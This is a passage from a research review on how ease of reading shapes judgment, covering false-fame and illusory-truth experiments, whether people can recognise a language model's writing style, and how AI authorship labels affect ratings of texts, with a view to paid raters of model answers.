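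The house style is also harder to separate from the text than the toner problem is. A clean copy of the applicant's essay would contain the same words, so readers can easily imagine it. Without its familiar phrasing, the first dough answer would be a different answer, and perhaps a less clear one.

In the 1991 music experiment, students adjusted more for ease than for difficulty, which seems to count against this asymmetry. But before they started, the researchers told them the music would help, made them listen to it for half a minute, and asked them to rate it. Raters do not usually get such an introduction to the style of the answers they are about to read.

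When a rater compares two answers, discounting the difficulty of one can partly correct the comparison, even if she doesn't discount the ease of the other. Suppose she adds half a point to the first dough answer because it reads smoothly and takes half a point off the second because it reads oddly. If she then realises that the second seems odd only because she has spent the week reading another style, she can restore its half point. This closes half of the resulting one-point gap without lowering the first answer's score.

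A rater who scores answers one at a time has no awkwardly written alternative to make allowances for. To correct for the house style, she would have to mark down an answer she found clear and pleasant, even though she could not name a flaw in it.

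## What happens when ease is given another explanation

Bornstein and D'Agostino's two-step model predicts that telling people they have seen a picture before will make them like it less, because they will attribute its ease of processing to the earlier viewing and discount it. In most experiments that have tested this prediction, the advantage of familiar items shrank, but the researchers disagree about why.

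### Believing that everything is old

In 1994, Bornstein and D'Agostino ran two experiments in which people viewed some items and later rated how much they liked those items and some new ones. Before the ratings, the researchers told one group that all the items they would rate were old, another that all were new, and a third nothing.

In the first experiment, the old items had appeared too briefly for people to notice them. The group told that all the items were old gave lower ratings than the other two groups, to both old and new items. Discounting could explain the lower ratings for old items but not for new ones, because an item that someone has never seen has no extra ease to discount. Being told that the items were all old may simply have made them sound dull. Bornstein and D'Agostino conceded that people might have been giving the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

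In the second experiment, people could see the items clearly the first time. All three groups liked the new items equally. The group that heard "all old" liked the old items least, the group that heard nothing liked them more, and the group that heard "all new" liked them most. Only the groups that heard nothing or "all new" liked the old items significantly more than the new ones. The two-step model predicts this pattern, which is the most direct evidence that people discount ease when they judge how much they like something.

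The instructions might have produced this pattern without any discounting, though. People who think every item is old have no reason to sort the items by familiarity, and may rate them on something else, such as how simple they look. People who hear that every item is new may suspect a trick and look for repeats. The researchers also told the "all new" group that the items would be similar to the earlier ones, which could have led that group to rate them by resemblance.

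### The new items may have moved instead

Angela Lee, who later ran the triangle-counting experiment, published a very similar study in the same year. People saw patterns, then rated how much they liked old and new ones after hearing either that they had seen them all before or that they had seen none of them. As in Bornstein and D'Agostino's second experiment, old patterns had a smaller advantage among people who were told they had seen them all. These people liked the old patterns just as much as the other group did, but they liked the new ones slightly more, a difference that was only marginally significant.

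Lee explained this by *uncertainty reduction*, the idea that people like things more when they feel less unsure about them. Someone told that a new pattern is old may find it vaguely familiar and so like it more. The same belief should also have made people like the old patterns more, but it did not. Lee suggested that people already felt as sure about the old patterns as they could.

Troy Chenier, in a 2010 dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, tried to settle the question without telling anyone which patterns were old. In each of ten rounds, 40 students saw 15 dot patterns for one second each, all distorted versions of one underlying pattern, the *prototype*. They then rated six patterns on a scale from 1 to 9. For half the students, five of the six came from the set they had just seen, so most of what they rated would feel familiar, while for the other half, five of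 the six were new. Everyone rated one prototype from the set they had seen and one from a set they had not.

The table compares the four experiments. Each entry describes how people who had reason to think the items were old compared with people who had reason to think they were new.

| Experiment | Why people might think the items were old | Liking for old items | Liking for new items |
|---|---|---|---|
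| Bornstein and D'Agostino, very brief viewing | The researchers said so | Lower | Lower |
| Bornstein and D'Agostino, clear viewing | The researchers said so | Lower | No different |
| Lee | The researcher said so | No different | Marginally higher |
| Chenier | Most of the patterns were old | No different (5.88 and 5.88) | Marginally higher (5.59 against 5.08) |

The data don't support a conclusion as strong as Chenier's, that the two-step model is not viable as an explanation of mere exposure. They show fairly clearly that the advantage of old prototypes shrank, from 0.80 to 0.29 points. But telling whether liking fell for the old prototypes or rose for the new ones requires comparing two separate groups of 20 students, whose ratings varied by about a point from person to person. With groups that small, the true difference in liking for the old prototypes could be as much as 0.6 points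 in either direction, which is more than the entire drop in their advantage.

The test is also indirect for two reasons. The students had seen only distortions of the "old" prototypes, never the prototypes themselves. Chenier also inferred what the students believed from the mixture of patterns they rated, and reported no check that they thought most of the patterns were old.

The 1994 studies differed in many details, including the items, how long people saw them and how long they waited before rating them, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The shrinking gap between ratings of familiar and unfamiliar items is the more dependable finding. Which rating moved makes no difference to someone choosing between a familiar item and an unfamiliar one, but it matters for the theory, because only a fall in liking for the familiar items would show that people had lowered their ratings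 to correct for ease.

Bornstein and D'Agostino also supported the model with their finding that exposure raises liking more when people barely see the items. In 2007, Ben Newell and David Shanks tried to repeat this and found the opposite. Exposure did not increase liking for items that people could not consciously see, and it increased liking for visible items only when people recognised them best. Newell and Shanks used three or nine exposures, while Bornstein and D'Agostino had used up to 20, so boredom may have played a larger part in the original study. Either way, there is little secure evidence that recognising something makes people like it less.

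### Famous surnames and one's own

Results are clearer for judgments of how common something is, which people often make by how easily examples come to mind (the *availability heuristic*). *The availability heuristic revisited* reports an experiment with 28 undergraduates, in which some were led to think that an irrelevant feature of the situation made recall easier, and others that it made recall harder. Students gave the lowest estimates when they thought the feature had helped and the highest when they thought it had hindered them. Although the sample is very small, both results are in the direction that discounting and augmentation predict.

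The researchers gave those students a rival explanation, but in Oppenheimer's *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (2004), people seem to have found one for themselves. Famous surnames come to mind easily, so by the availability heuristic they should seem common, but people judged them rarer than matched ordinary ones. Oppenheimer's explanation is that people knew why the famous names came to mind so easily and corrected for it, and since they judged those names rarer, they must have corrected too much.

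The result could also arise without any correction, because a famous surname may make people picture one celebrity instead of the thousands of strangers who share it, and so feel unusual. Oppenheimer's other two experiments reduce this concern. In one, people discounted how easily their own surname came to mind, although most of them were presumably not famous. In the other, which asked how often letters occur and used people's own initials, bringing another cause to mind was enough to make people discount the ease.

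In all of these cases, people readily think of the rival cause when they see the item. A president's surname usually makes them think of the president, and they already know why their own names are familiar. A reader who has spent a week on one model's answers has an equally good explanation for why the next one reads easily, but seeing that answer doesn't bring the week to mind.

### Becoming famous overnight

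In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) studied a case where people easily forget why something feels familiar. Students read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and were told that none of the people were famous. They later judged whether each name on a new list was famous. That list mixed the old names with new non-famous names and the names of mildly famous people, such as the runner Roger Bannister. Reading a name once makes it feel more familiar, and a familiar name can seem famous. But a student who remembers reading the name on the first list can be certain that the person isn't famous.

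The table shows how often students wrongly called a non-famous name famous. The last four rows come from *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989). In that study, some students listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits, either while reading the first list or while judging fame.

| Situation | Names read once before | New names |
|---|---|---|
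| Judging fame straight after reading the list | 12% | 21% |
| Judging fame a day later | 16% | 8% |
| Longer list, judging fame only | 38% | 32% |
| Longer list, also saying whether each name was on it | 20% | 23% |
| Full attention while reading the list | 19% | 31% |
| Listening for digits while reading the list | 27% | 17% |
| Full attention while judging fame | 13% | 18% |
| Listening for digits while judging fame | 28% | 14% |

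Students who could remember why a name was familiar discounted the familiarity. A day's delay or a second task made students mistake such names for famous ones again. Dividing attention seems to have weakened students' memory for the source of the familiarity without weakening the feeling itself. In another experiment by Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, with 64 students, listening for digits while reading names cut later recognition of them from 65 to 43 percent, but reading a name still made it seem more famous by as much as before.

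The clearest evidence comes from the longer list. Students who judged only fame were misled, but students given the same list who also had to say whether they had read each name before were not. The first group could therefore have remembered the sources of more names than they did, but the fame question didn't prompt them to try. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that remembering where a feeling came from is separate from using it, and that people often skip the remembering when it takes effort and rarely helps.

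These experiments are small, with 12 to 20 students in most groups. The study that divided attention during the fame judgments also excluded 11 of the 27 people who did the listening task because they missed too many digits. The old names did not mislead the excluded students. This fits the account, since they may have neglected the digits to keep checking their memory, but excluding them means the result comes from people who could manage both tasks.

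False fame also differs from discounting because students who remember a name from the first list don't have to work out how much of its familiarity the list caused. They know the name isn't famous, because no name on that list was. This also explains why students sometimes judged old names famous less often than new ones, so we don't need to assume that they overcorrected.

A further experiment by Jacoby, Brown and colleagues removed this shortcut. Sixteen students read a list of names, were told that half were famous and half were not, and were asked to ignore any memory of the list. Having read a name there could now explain some of its familiarity but was no clue to whether it was famous. The students failed to correct for this added familiarity. Reading a non-famous name raised the chance that they judged it famous from 23 to 32 percent, and reading a famous name raised it from 63 to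 74 percent.

After the warning, participants did become better at telling famous names from non-famous ones than they had been in an earlier phase without any old names, probably because they relied less on familiarity and more on what they knew about the people. Of the false fame experiments, this one is closest to a rater's situation, since a rater who knows that a style is familiar still doesn't know whether the answer is good.

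### Warnings about repeated statements

Repetition also makes statements seem truer. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) tried to remove this effect by telling people about it and asking them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they advised people to consider whether they had already seen a statement, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood. The effect was then smaller but did not disappear, and they found no sign of overcorrection.

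Participants' own reports suggest why the reduction was only partial. Of the 73 whose strategies Nadarevic and Aßfalg describe for the second experiment, only 26 said they had considered whether a statement was repeated. One of them wrote, "I erred on the false side for repeated statements I was not sure about." Another 32 had tried to judge by knowledge, logic or plausibility alone, and the other 15 used other strategies, such as answering as if they were seeing everything for the first time. The average may therefore have fallen only partly because a minority discounted a good deal while the rest tried something that didn't work, rather than because everyone discounted a little.

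Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, tested a simpler warning. Participants read 36 obscure claims, such as "Kava is a beverage made from the root of the pepper plant", and later rated the same claims mixed with 36 new ones. Some learned before the first reading that half the claims were false.

In the first experiment, 220 students rated the claims three to six days later. Without a warning, they put 70 percent of the repeated claims and 51 percent of the new ones on the "true" side of the scale. With the warning, the figures were 60 and 51 percent. A second experiment, with 282 people and a 20-minute delay, varied when the warning came. Repetition raised acceptance by about 31 points without a warning and by 12 points when the warning came both before the first reading and before the rating. A warning given only before the rating did not reduce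 the effect, which was about 34 points. A third experiment, with 404 people, found the same difference in timing, and the results did not depend on whether the researchers said that "half" or "some" of the claims were false.

The early warning passes one test for discounting because it lowered ratings of the repeated claims but not of the new ones. However, it was about the claims themselves and did not explain why the repeated ones felt easier to process. It also had no effect while people were feeling that ease. Jalbert and colleagues think that people who expect falsehoods read more critically the first time, though these readers did not become consistently better at telling true claims from false ones. They may have remembered the claims as doubtful, which would lower their later ratings without any correction for ease.

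All the participants in these experiments also learned, just before the rating, that they had seen half of the claims before. Repeated claims still had a large advantage, even though participants knew about the real cause of the ease. Evidently, people who know they have seen a claim before don't conclude that this is why it seems true.

*Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* reports that warnings specifically reduce the extra credibility of repeated statements, whereas surrounding the statements with blatantly true or blatantly false ones changes the credibility of repeated and new statements alike. Nadarevic and Ziegler write in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets* that earlier attempts to remove the effect by explaining it had limited success. Ian Begg and colleagues in 1992 and Ian Skurnik and colleagues in 2005 found that telling people which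 statements are false doesn't reliably protect them from the effect either. A label of "false" only helps someone who remembers it, and the false fame studies suggest that familiarity can outlast that kind of memory.

### What discounting seems to need

People corrected for ease in some of these experiments and not in others, and four conditions seem to explain the difference. While judging, a person must have another possible cause of the ease in mind, believe that it makes processing easier, have attention to spare, and want to correct. No experiment has varied all four conditions together, so this list comes from comparing separate studies.

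The best-supported requirement is that people have the rival cause in mind when they make each judgment. The students who judged fame and also said whether they had read each name before were prompted with every name, and this was enough to make them discount the ease. A general statement before the task, such as "half of these are ones you have seen", is much weaker because people have to connect the cause with each item themselves.

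The role of belief in the explanation is harder to isolate. Nadarevic and Aßfalg told participants plainly that repetition makes statements seem true, but this reduced the repetition effect only when the researchers also checked that participants had understood the explanation. People may accept that repetition influences others, or judgments in general, without thinking it explains their own reaction to a particular statement.

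A person needs spare attention when she first meets the material, to remember its source later, and again when she judges it, to look for that source. Jacoby and colleagues mention related work in which older adults were more prone to false fame than younger ones, even when both groups recognised the listed names equally well if asked. The older adults remembered the names but were less likely to use that memory when judging fame.

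The evidence on motivation is mixed. Raghubir and Menon (2005) list greater personal relevance among the conditions under which people stop relying on ease of recall. Yet Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite findings that repetition makes statements seem truer even when people earn money for accurate answers, and even when a reliable source advises them. Jalbert and colleagues add that stressing accuracy weakens the effect of easy-to-read print on judged truth, but works less well against repetition. Wanting to be right helps only people who know what is misleading them, so someone who has money at stake but doesn't suspect repetition will think harder about the claim and may still feel that it is true.

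Evidence also suggests that meeting such conditions may not be enough. In four studies by Menon and Raghubir (2003), ease of recall still influenced people's judgments after the researchers had discredited it as a source of information. They argue that people use ease automatically, without intending to, and that it only has to be accessible to have an effect. In a later paper, they accept that ease stops being informative when something actively discredits it. The two claims are compatible if discrediting usually removes part of the influence and occasionally all of it, which is what the studies of warnings found.

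Even someone who meets all four conditions has to decide how much to discount. According to Jacoby and colleagues, the judge would have to answer the question, "How familiar would this name seem if I had ..." People have no direct way to know. Some names gain more familiarity from a single reading than others, because they resemble famous names or have an unusual spelling, so discounting every name by the same amount would be too much for some and too little for others. People seem to have discounted too much with surnames and too little with repeated statements. The rater with the dough answers would have to imagine how the first one would read to someone who had not spent the week on three hundred others like it.

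## Whether raters can recognise a model's house style

Raters can't discount a style they haven't noticed. Noticing it could mean telling a model's text from a person's, telling one model's text from another's, or knowing that a text is easy to read because of its style. Most research is on the first ability, which paid raters need least because they usually know that a model wrote what they are rating. Discounting depends more on the other two.

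### Telling a model's text from a person's

People without special experience do little better than guessing when they try to recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect a book is AI-written, summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by AI. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent.

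Readers in two 2026 studies also had trouble telling whether a model had written or altered a text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts, and their scores for human and machine writing differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Practice didn't obviously help. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, and people increasingly called everything fake. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports 856 judgments of whether a model had altered a post. Readers were right 49.1 percent of the time, wrong 37.7 percent, and otherwise said they didn't know. They recognised 67.3 percent of the human posts but only 43.0 percent of the altered ones, apparently because they assumed a person had written a post unless something in it suggested otherwise.

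Some groups do better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, participants were 76 percent accurate at identifying whether a person or an AI had written answers to open-ended survey questions.

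Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers $2 a text to judge whether a person or a model had written it. The human articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and the model wrote its articles under the same headlines. The first batch had 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Four freelancers who did not use language models for writing caught 56.7 percent of the model's articles, but they also attributed about half of the human articles to a model. A fifth, who edited model text every day, made almost no mistakes.

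The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the first high-scoring rater's. Without any training or feedback, these five frequent users identified 92.7 percent of the model's articles and mislabelled 3.3 percent of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Because the researchers chose four of the five to match the first, the study shows that such readers exist but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that using models made them good at this, since people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take editing work.

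The weaker annotators suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and they thought that people write more grammatically than machines. The frequent users looked instead for overused words, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures, such as vaguely optimistic endings. Yet the weaker annotators rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39. A rater who feels sure that she knows a model's style may therefore be wrong about it.

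People who have used language models aren't necessarily good at detecting their text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with training in machine learning or a related subject, all of whom had used such models. Some guessed how much a model had contributed to research abstracts. They could not reliably separate human abstracts from ones a model had written or edited, though they were confident in their guesses. Abstracts are short and conventional, so a model's house style may be hard to see in them. People in technical jobs may also use models mostly for things other than prose, as some of Russell and colleagues' weaker annotators did.

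All of these studies told readers to look for a machine. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people first compared human and computer-written moral passages on ten qualities, without being told that a computer had written any. When the researchers then asked who wrote the passages, only seven people (2.5 percent) guessed that some came from a machine. These participants were in a position closer to a rater's, because a rater's instructions ask only which explanation is better.

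### Telling one model from another

To discount a house style, a rater only has to sense that an answer resembles the others she has been reading, even if she can't name the model that wrote it.

A text alone can be enough to identify the model that wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but accuracy was at most 35 percent for eight other companies. Texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were usually mistaken for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. *StoryScope* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted stories by six sources, one human and five models. It scored 77.3 percent on a measure that combines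 missed and mistaken identifications, where chance would give 16.7. Claude was the most distinctive model, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi were hard to tell apart.

Similarity between models' styles matters for discounting. If Kimi's prose resembles Claude's, a rater who has spent her week reading Claude's answers should find Kimi's easy to read too, and knowing that the answers came from different companies would mislead her about why.

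The evidence on human raters is indirect. In *Can Humans Tell?*, no model's text stood out as machine-written, and readers rated text from small open models no differently from GPT-4o's. In the LinkedIn study, when the models were told not to sound like AI, readers spotted 52.6 percent of the posts altered by Claude and 37.8 percent of those altered by Gemma, a Google model. Readers only had to identify posts as AI, so the gap shows that Claude's changes were easier to notice, but not that anyone recognised them as Claude's.

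The table shows how many of each model's articles each of Russell and colleagues' five frequent users correctly identified. The share of human articles they wrongly labelled as AI-written is in brackets. Each figure is based on 30 articles.

| Annotator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) |
| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 90% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 17% (0%) |
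| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) |

Annotator 2 had never used Claude and relied more than the others on a mental list of words that AI overuses. Those words seem to have been ChatGPT's. Three other annotators who were also new to Claude caught at least 97 percent of its articles, so they must have been responding to something the two models share. Annotator 3 treated informality as a sign of a human writer, but o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, could write informally.

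Some readers, then, know one model's habits, and others know the habits that models share. Either kind of rater could notice that the first dough answer resembles what she has read that week. A rater who knows the shared habits would have more trouble choosing between two models' answers, because both would seem familiar.

### Crediting a well-liked text to a person

People may also judge who wrote a text by how much they like it. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had people read five poems by well-known poets and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. The 230 participants who had to guess whether a person or AI wrote each poem were right 47.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They judged 61 percent of the AI poems to be human-written, compared with 55 percent of the human poems, and they also rated the AI poems as better (5.30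 compared with 4.18 out of 7). Porter and Machery proposed that readers treat their preference for a poem as evidence that a person wrote it.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed these data. A reader who rated one poem a point higher than another was 11.5 percentage points more likely to call the higher-rated one human, after controlling for her general tendency to say "human" and for how human each poem looked to readers overall. The link was equally strong for AI and human poems.

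Their larger dataset came from an online test in which 11,123 blog readers judged whether people or AI had made 50 pictures. Of these readers, 9,152 also chose a favourite from the pictures they had judged. They called their favourite human 76.6 percent of the time, while other people called the same pictures human 54.6 percent of the time. After similar adjustments, the difference was 22.1 points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and about as large for AI-made favourites as for human ones, so it can't come only from people recognising famous paintings.

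Neither dataset shows whether people formed an opinion of a work before or after deciding who made it. They may like a work more because they already believe a person made it, and the blog readers named a favourite only after judging all the pictures. The poetry readers rated each poem before guessing its author, but the consent page had told them that the study was about authorship, so they could have been guessing as they read. People may also want their answers to agree. Chen and colleagues suggest a test similar to Schwarz's rainy-day interviews. If people use their pleasure as evidence of a human author, pointing out an unrelated cause of the pleasure should weaken the link between liking a work and attributing it to a person.

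The link is also with liking, and nobody measured how easy the poems or pictures were to process. If ease is part of why people like a text, though, they are most likely to credit a model's text to a person when it is easy to process. A reader who does this won't discount for a model's style, because she thinks a person wrote the text. She will apply any discount for machine writing to the clumsier texts instead. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which may share data with *Can Humans Tell?*, reports a similar imbalance. Participants identified 58.6 percent of fake AI-written items as AI's work but only 44.6 percent of truthful ones.

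A few people instead treat smoothness as a sign of AI. When Chen and colleagues searched people's explanations for their judgments, phrases such as "too perfect" or "too smooth" usually accompanied a verdict of "AI", but they appeared in only 1.4 percent of the explanations for pictures and 0.7 percent of those for poems. Experience may also matter. Among the 63 people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, the link between favourites and human authorship was only 7.4 points, though an estimate from so few people is rough.

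A paid rater who knows that both dough answers came from models can't mistake either for a person's, but she might make a similar error by deciding that the answer she likes came from the better model. She would then attribute how easy it was to read to the model's skill, and would have no reason to consider her own recent reading as a cause.

### Knowing what makes the text easy

The frequent users of language models in Russell and colleagues' study could describe a model's style in detail, and they used that knowledge to judge whether a person or a model wrote an article. The researchers didn't ask whether the same features made the article easier to read. A rater could spot every "crucial" in an answer and still believe she prefers it for its clarity.

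Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators and Verbal Judgments in the Perception of Translation Quality*, came closer to testing this. They showed 44 Chinese-English bilingual students short Chinese poems beside English versions and asked them to rate the translations from one to five stars. The lines of the Chinese poem were either in the same order as the English or in a different order. Students rated translations higher when the order matched (3.75 stars against 3.48) and tended to judge them about a second and a half sooner.

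Afterwards, the researchers asked the students directly whether the line order had affected their ratings, and 32 of the 44 said it had not. Students often attributed their ratings to "flow" or wording. They seem to have felt the ease without identifying its cause, even when the interviewer named it.

Some of the students who denied the influence were probably affected too. If the other 12 had produced the whole effect, each would have had to give matching translations about one extra star to create the average difference of about a quarter of a star. The result still needs repeating, because the article reports the same test statistic for two different effects, with different p-values. Line order can also be a fair reason to prefer a translation, so the students may have rewarded a real merit without knowing it.

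Larger datasets also suggest that written criteria don't fully capture people's preferences. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes, prizes and editors' decisions. They compared how well a model could predict these judgments from written criteria and from the texts themselves. The criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Human annotators helped characterise what the criteria missed, and found that it mattered most when work was novel, surprising or clearly written.

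Clear writing is the item on that list closest to processing ease, so a rubric may miss some of the effect of ease on judgment. However, algorithms wrote the criteria, and nobody asked the voters and editors to explain their choices. Spangher and colleagues' result concerns the limits of written criteria, and an individual rater might explain more, or less, of her own judgment than the criteria do.

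Some readers can identify ease of reading when asked a question that prompts it. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) gave 101 people pairs of short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was kitschier and what "kitsch" meant to them. Seventeen people defined it as writing that is easy to read and instantly accessible, and they chose the model's story as the kitschier one 70.6 percent of the time. But they were describing the story, and ease that came from their earlier reading would be harder to notice because it isn't in the text.

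### Which of these readers resemble paid raters

Akpinar and colleagues' readers were recruited most like raters, since 53 of the 69 came through a professional annotation vendor. They were unusually well educated, though, and each judged only a few sets of abstracts, so they had no chance to get used to one model's prose. Klinge and colleagues also ran a pilot with 60 paid participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and only four defined kitsch as easy reading.

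Russell and colleagues' five frequent users also resemble experienced raters in that both handle model prose constantly. A rater who has spent months on one model's answers may well recognise its style, at least when asked to. It is less clear whether she would notice it unprompted, because the five users' only task was to look for it.

The people in the picture test were volunteers from a blog's readership and were probably more interested in AI than most people. The bilingual students had no training in translation and read poems instead of a model's answers. But like raters, they gave quick scores for overall quality, and they are the only readers here who then had to say whether a particular feature had changed their scores.

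## Whether recognising the style lowers ratings, and whether that is discounting

A rater who recognises a model's style may rate the text lower because she dislikes AI writing, thinks the model put no effort into it, or doubts its facts. She may also rate it lower because she is discounting, that is, attributing some of the text's ease to the style.

Only discounting, though, should lower ratings of easy text more than ratings of hard text. Suppose, in the formula from the attribution account, that two answers each deserve 4 points on their content and that w is 0.5. One reads 2 points easier than the rater expected and the other reads as easily as she expected, so she gives them 5 and 4. If she then learns that a model wrote both, dislike or doubt might lower each rating by half a point, to 4.5 and 3.5. If she discounts the ease instead, the easier answer falls to 4 and the other stays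 at 4.

Most experiments tell readers who wrote a text instead of waiting for them to recognise its style. This doesn't test whether readers notice the style, and many don't, but it lets researchers change the stated author without changing the text.

### Thirty styles under true and false names

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each from a plain account of the incident and a short instruction naming the style. Each of 556 participants saw five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the right names, and some saw the names swapped.

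Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time when the passages had no names on them, 47.8 percent when the names were correct and 61.5 percent when the names were swapped. Putting a person's name on the passage instead of GPT-4's raised how often participants chose it by 13.7 points, a fairly small effect by the usual standards (Cohen's h = 0.28).

We can't tell a penalty for AI from a bonus for people in these figures, because participants who saw one author's name always saw the other's too. The human label also named a celebrated writer. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on model judges.

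Nobody measured how easy the passages were to read, but two of the styles allow a rough check for discounting. Wright's Cockney passage spells out the accent so heavily that readers may have to sound it out, while GPT-4's mostly uses normal spelling with words such as "bloke". Queneau's science fiction passage is full of invented words, while GPT-4's simply moves the story into space. GPT-4's version is probably easier to read in both cases, so if people were discounting ease, the names should have mattered more than usual. For the Cockney passage, swapping the names raised GPT-4's share by 11.6 points, slightly less than average. For science fiction, GPT-4's share was higher with the right names (61.3 percent) than with swapped ones (54.5 percent). Only about 30 people judged each style under each set of names, so either figure could be off by 20 points or more, which makes this weak evidence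 against discounting.

A larger study might find that the penalty grows with ease, but for a reason other than discounting. Haverals and Martin suggest that evaluators treat conventional features as signs of skill when they think a person wrote the text, and as signs of formula when they think a machine did. Conventional text tends to be easy to read, so the penalty would be largest for easy text even if readers never considered how easily they read it. To rule this out, an experiment would have to make text easier to read without making it more conventional.

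### What readers think about effort

Doubts about effort are easier to measure. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) recruited 300 people to read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The page credited the story to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to no one. The researchers excluded 46 people, nearly all because they couldn't recall what the page had said about the author.

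The remaining 254 rated the stories for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend them. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author. None of the differences was significant, but with about 80 people in each group, the AI label could still have lowered ratings by as much as 0.6 points.

The label had a far larger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. The typical guess was 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, including those who knew Claude had written it (r = .37).

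If believing that a story took less effort reduced enjoyment, the AI label should have made people enjoy the stories less. Todasco and Cesare's estimates imply that this effect should have lowered enjoyment of one story by about one point, but enjoyment was slightly higher under Claude's name than under the human one (4.88 against 4.79). Enjoyment of the other story was lower under Claude's name (4.88 against 5.44), by about as much as the estimates imply. Part of the link between estimated writing time and enjoyment may arise because people guess that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

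Readers' attitudes towards AI gave clearer evidence that some people dislike AI authorship. People who felt more positive about AI were much more willing to recommend a story under Claude's name, but only a little more willing to recommend one under the human name. The study can't test discounting because the researchers did not vary how easy the stories were to read.

### Leniency towards human authors

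In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment, crediting it to a person, an AI, a person with AI help or an AI with human help. People had written all the comments with AI help, whatever the label.

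Comments with sound reasoning received similar ratings under every label. Comments with a fallacy averaged 3.35 when readers thought a person had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 with no label. Readers were therefore no harsher with the AI label than with no label, but they were more lenient with the human label. Participants who saw either label that put a person in the lead finished about three minutes sooner than the others, so they may have read less critically.

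The table compares the three studies.

| What the researchers measured | Human name or label | AI name or label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin: how often people chose GPT-4's passage | 61.5% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Todasco and Cesare: overall rating of a story (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.52 | 4.37 |
| Nahar and colleagues: rated logic of a flawed comment (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.53 | 2.40 |

If people discount a text's ease when they learn that a model wrote it, they should rate it lower than people who know nothing about its author. Only the participants in Haverals and Martin's study gave lower ratings, and they always saw GPT-4's name beside Queneau's. Readers who see no label might suspect AI and rate the text lower too, which would hide any discounting. But in Todasco and Cesare's study, people who saw no author's name typically guessed that the story took 75 minutes to write, so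 most of them probably assumed that a person wrote it.

### Doubts about accuracy

Readers of news may care more about truth than about effort. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"* describes two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 participants. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people trust them less and less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The participants assumed that an AI had written the whole article. This looks like general distrust of automated news, though discounting could also lower ratings this way if all the headlines were equally easy to read.

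Labels have less effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If ease helped make the messages persuasive, the label didn't lead people to discount much of its effect.

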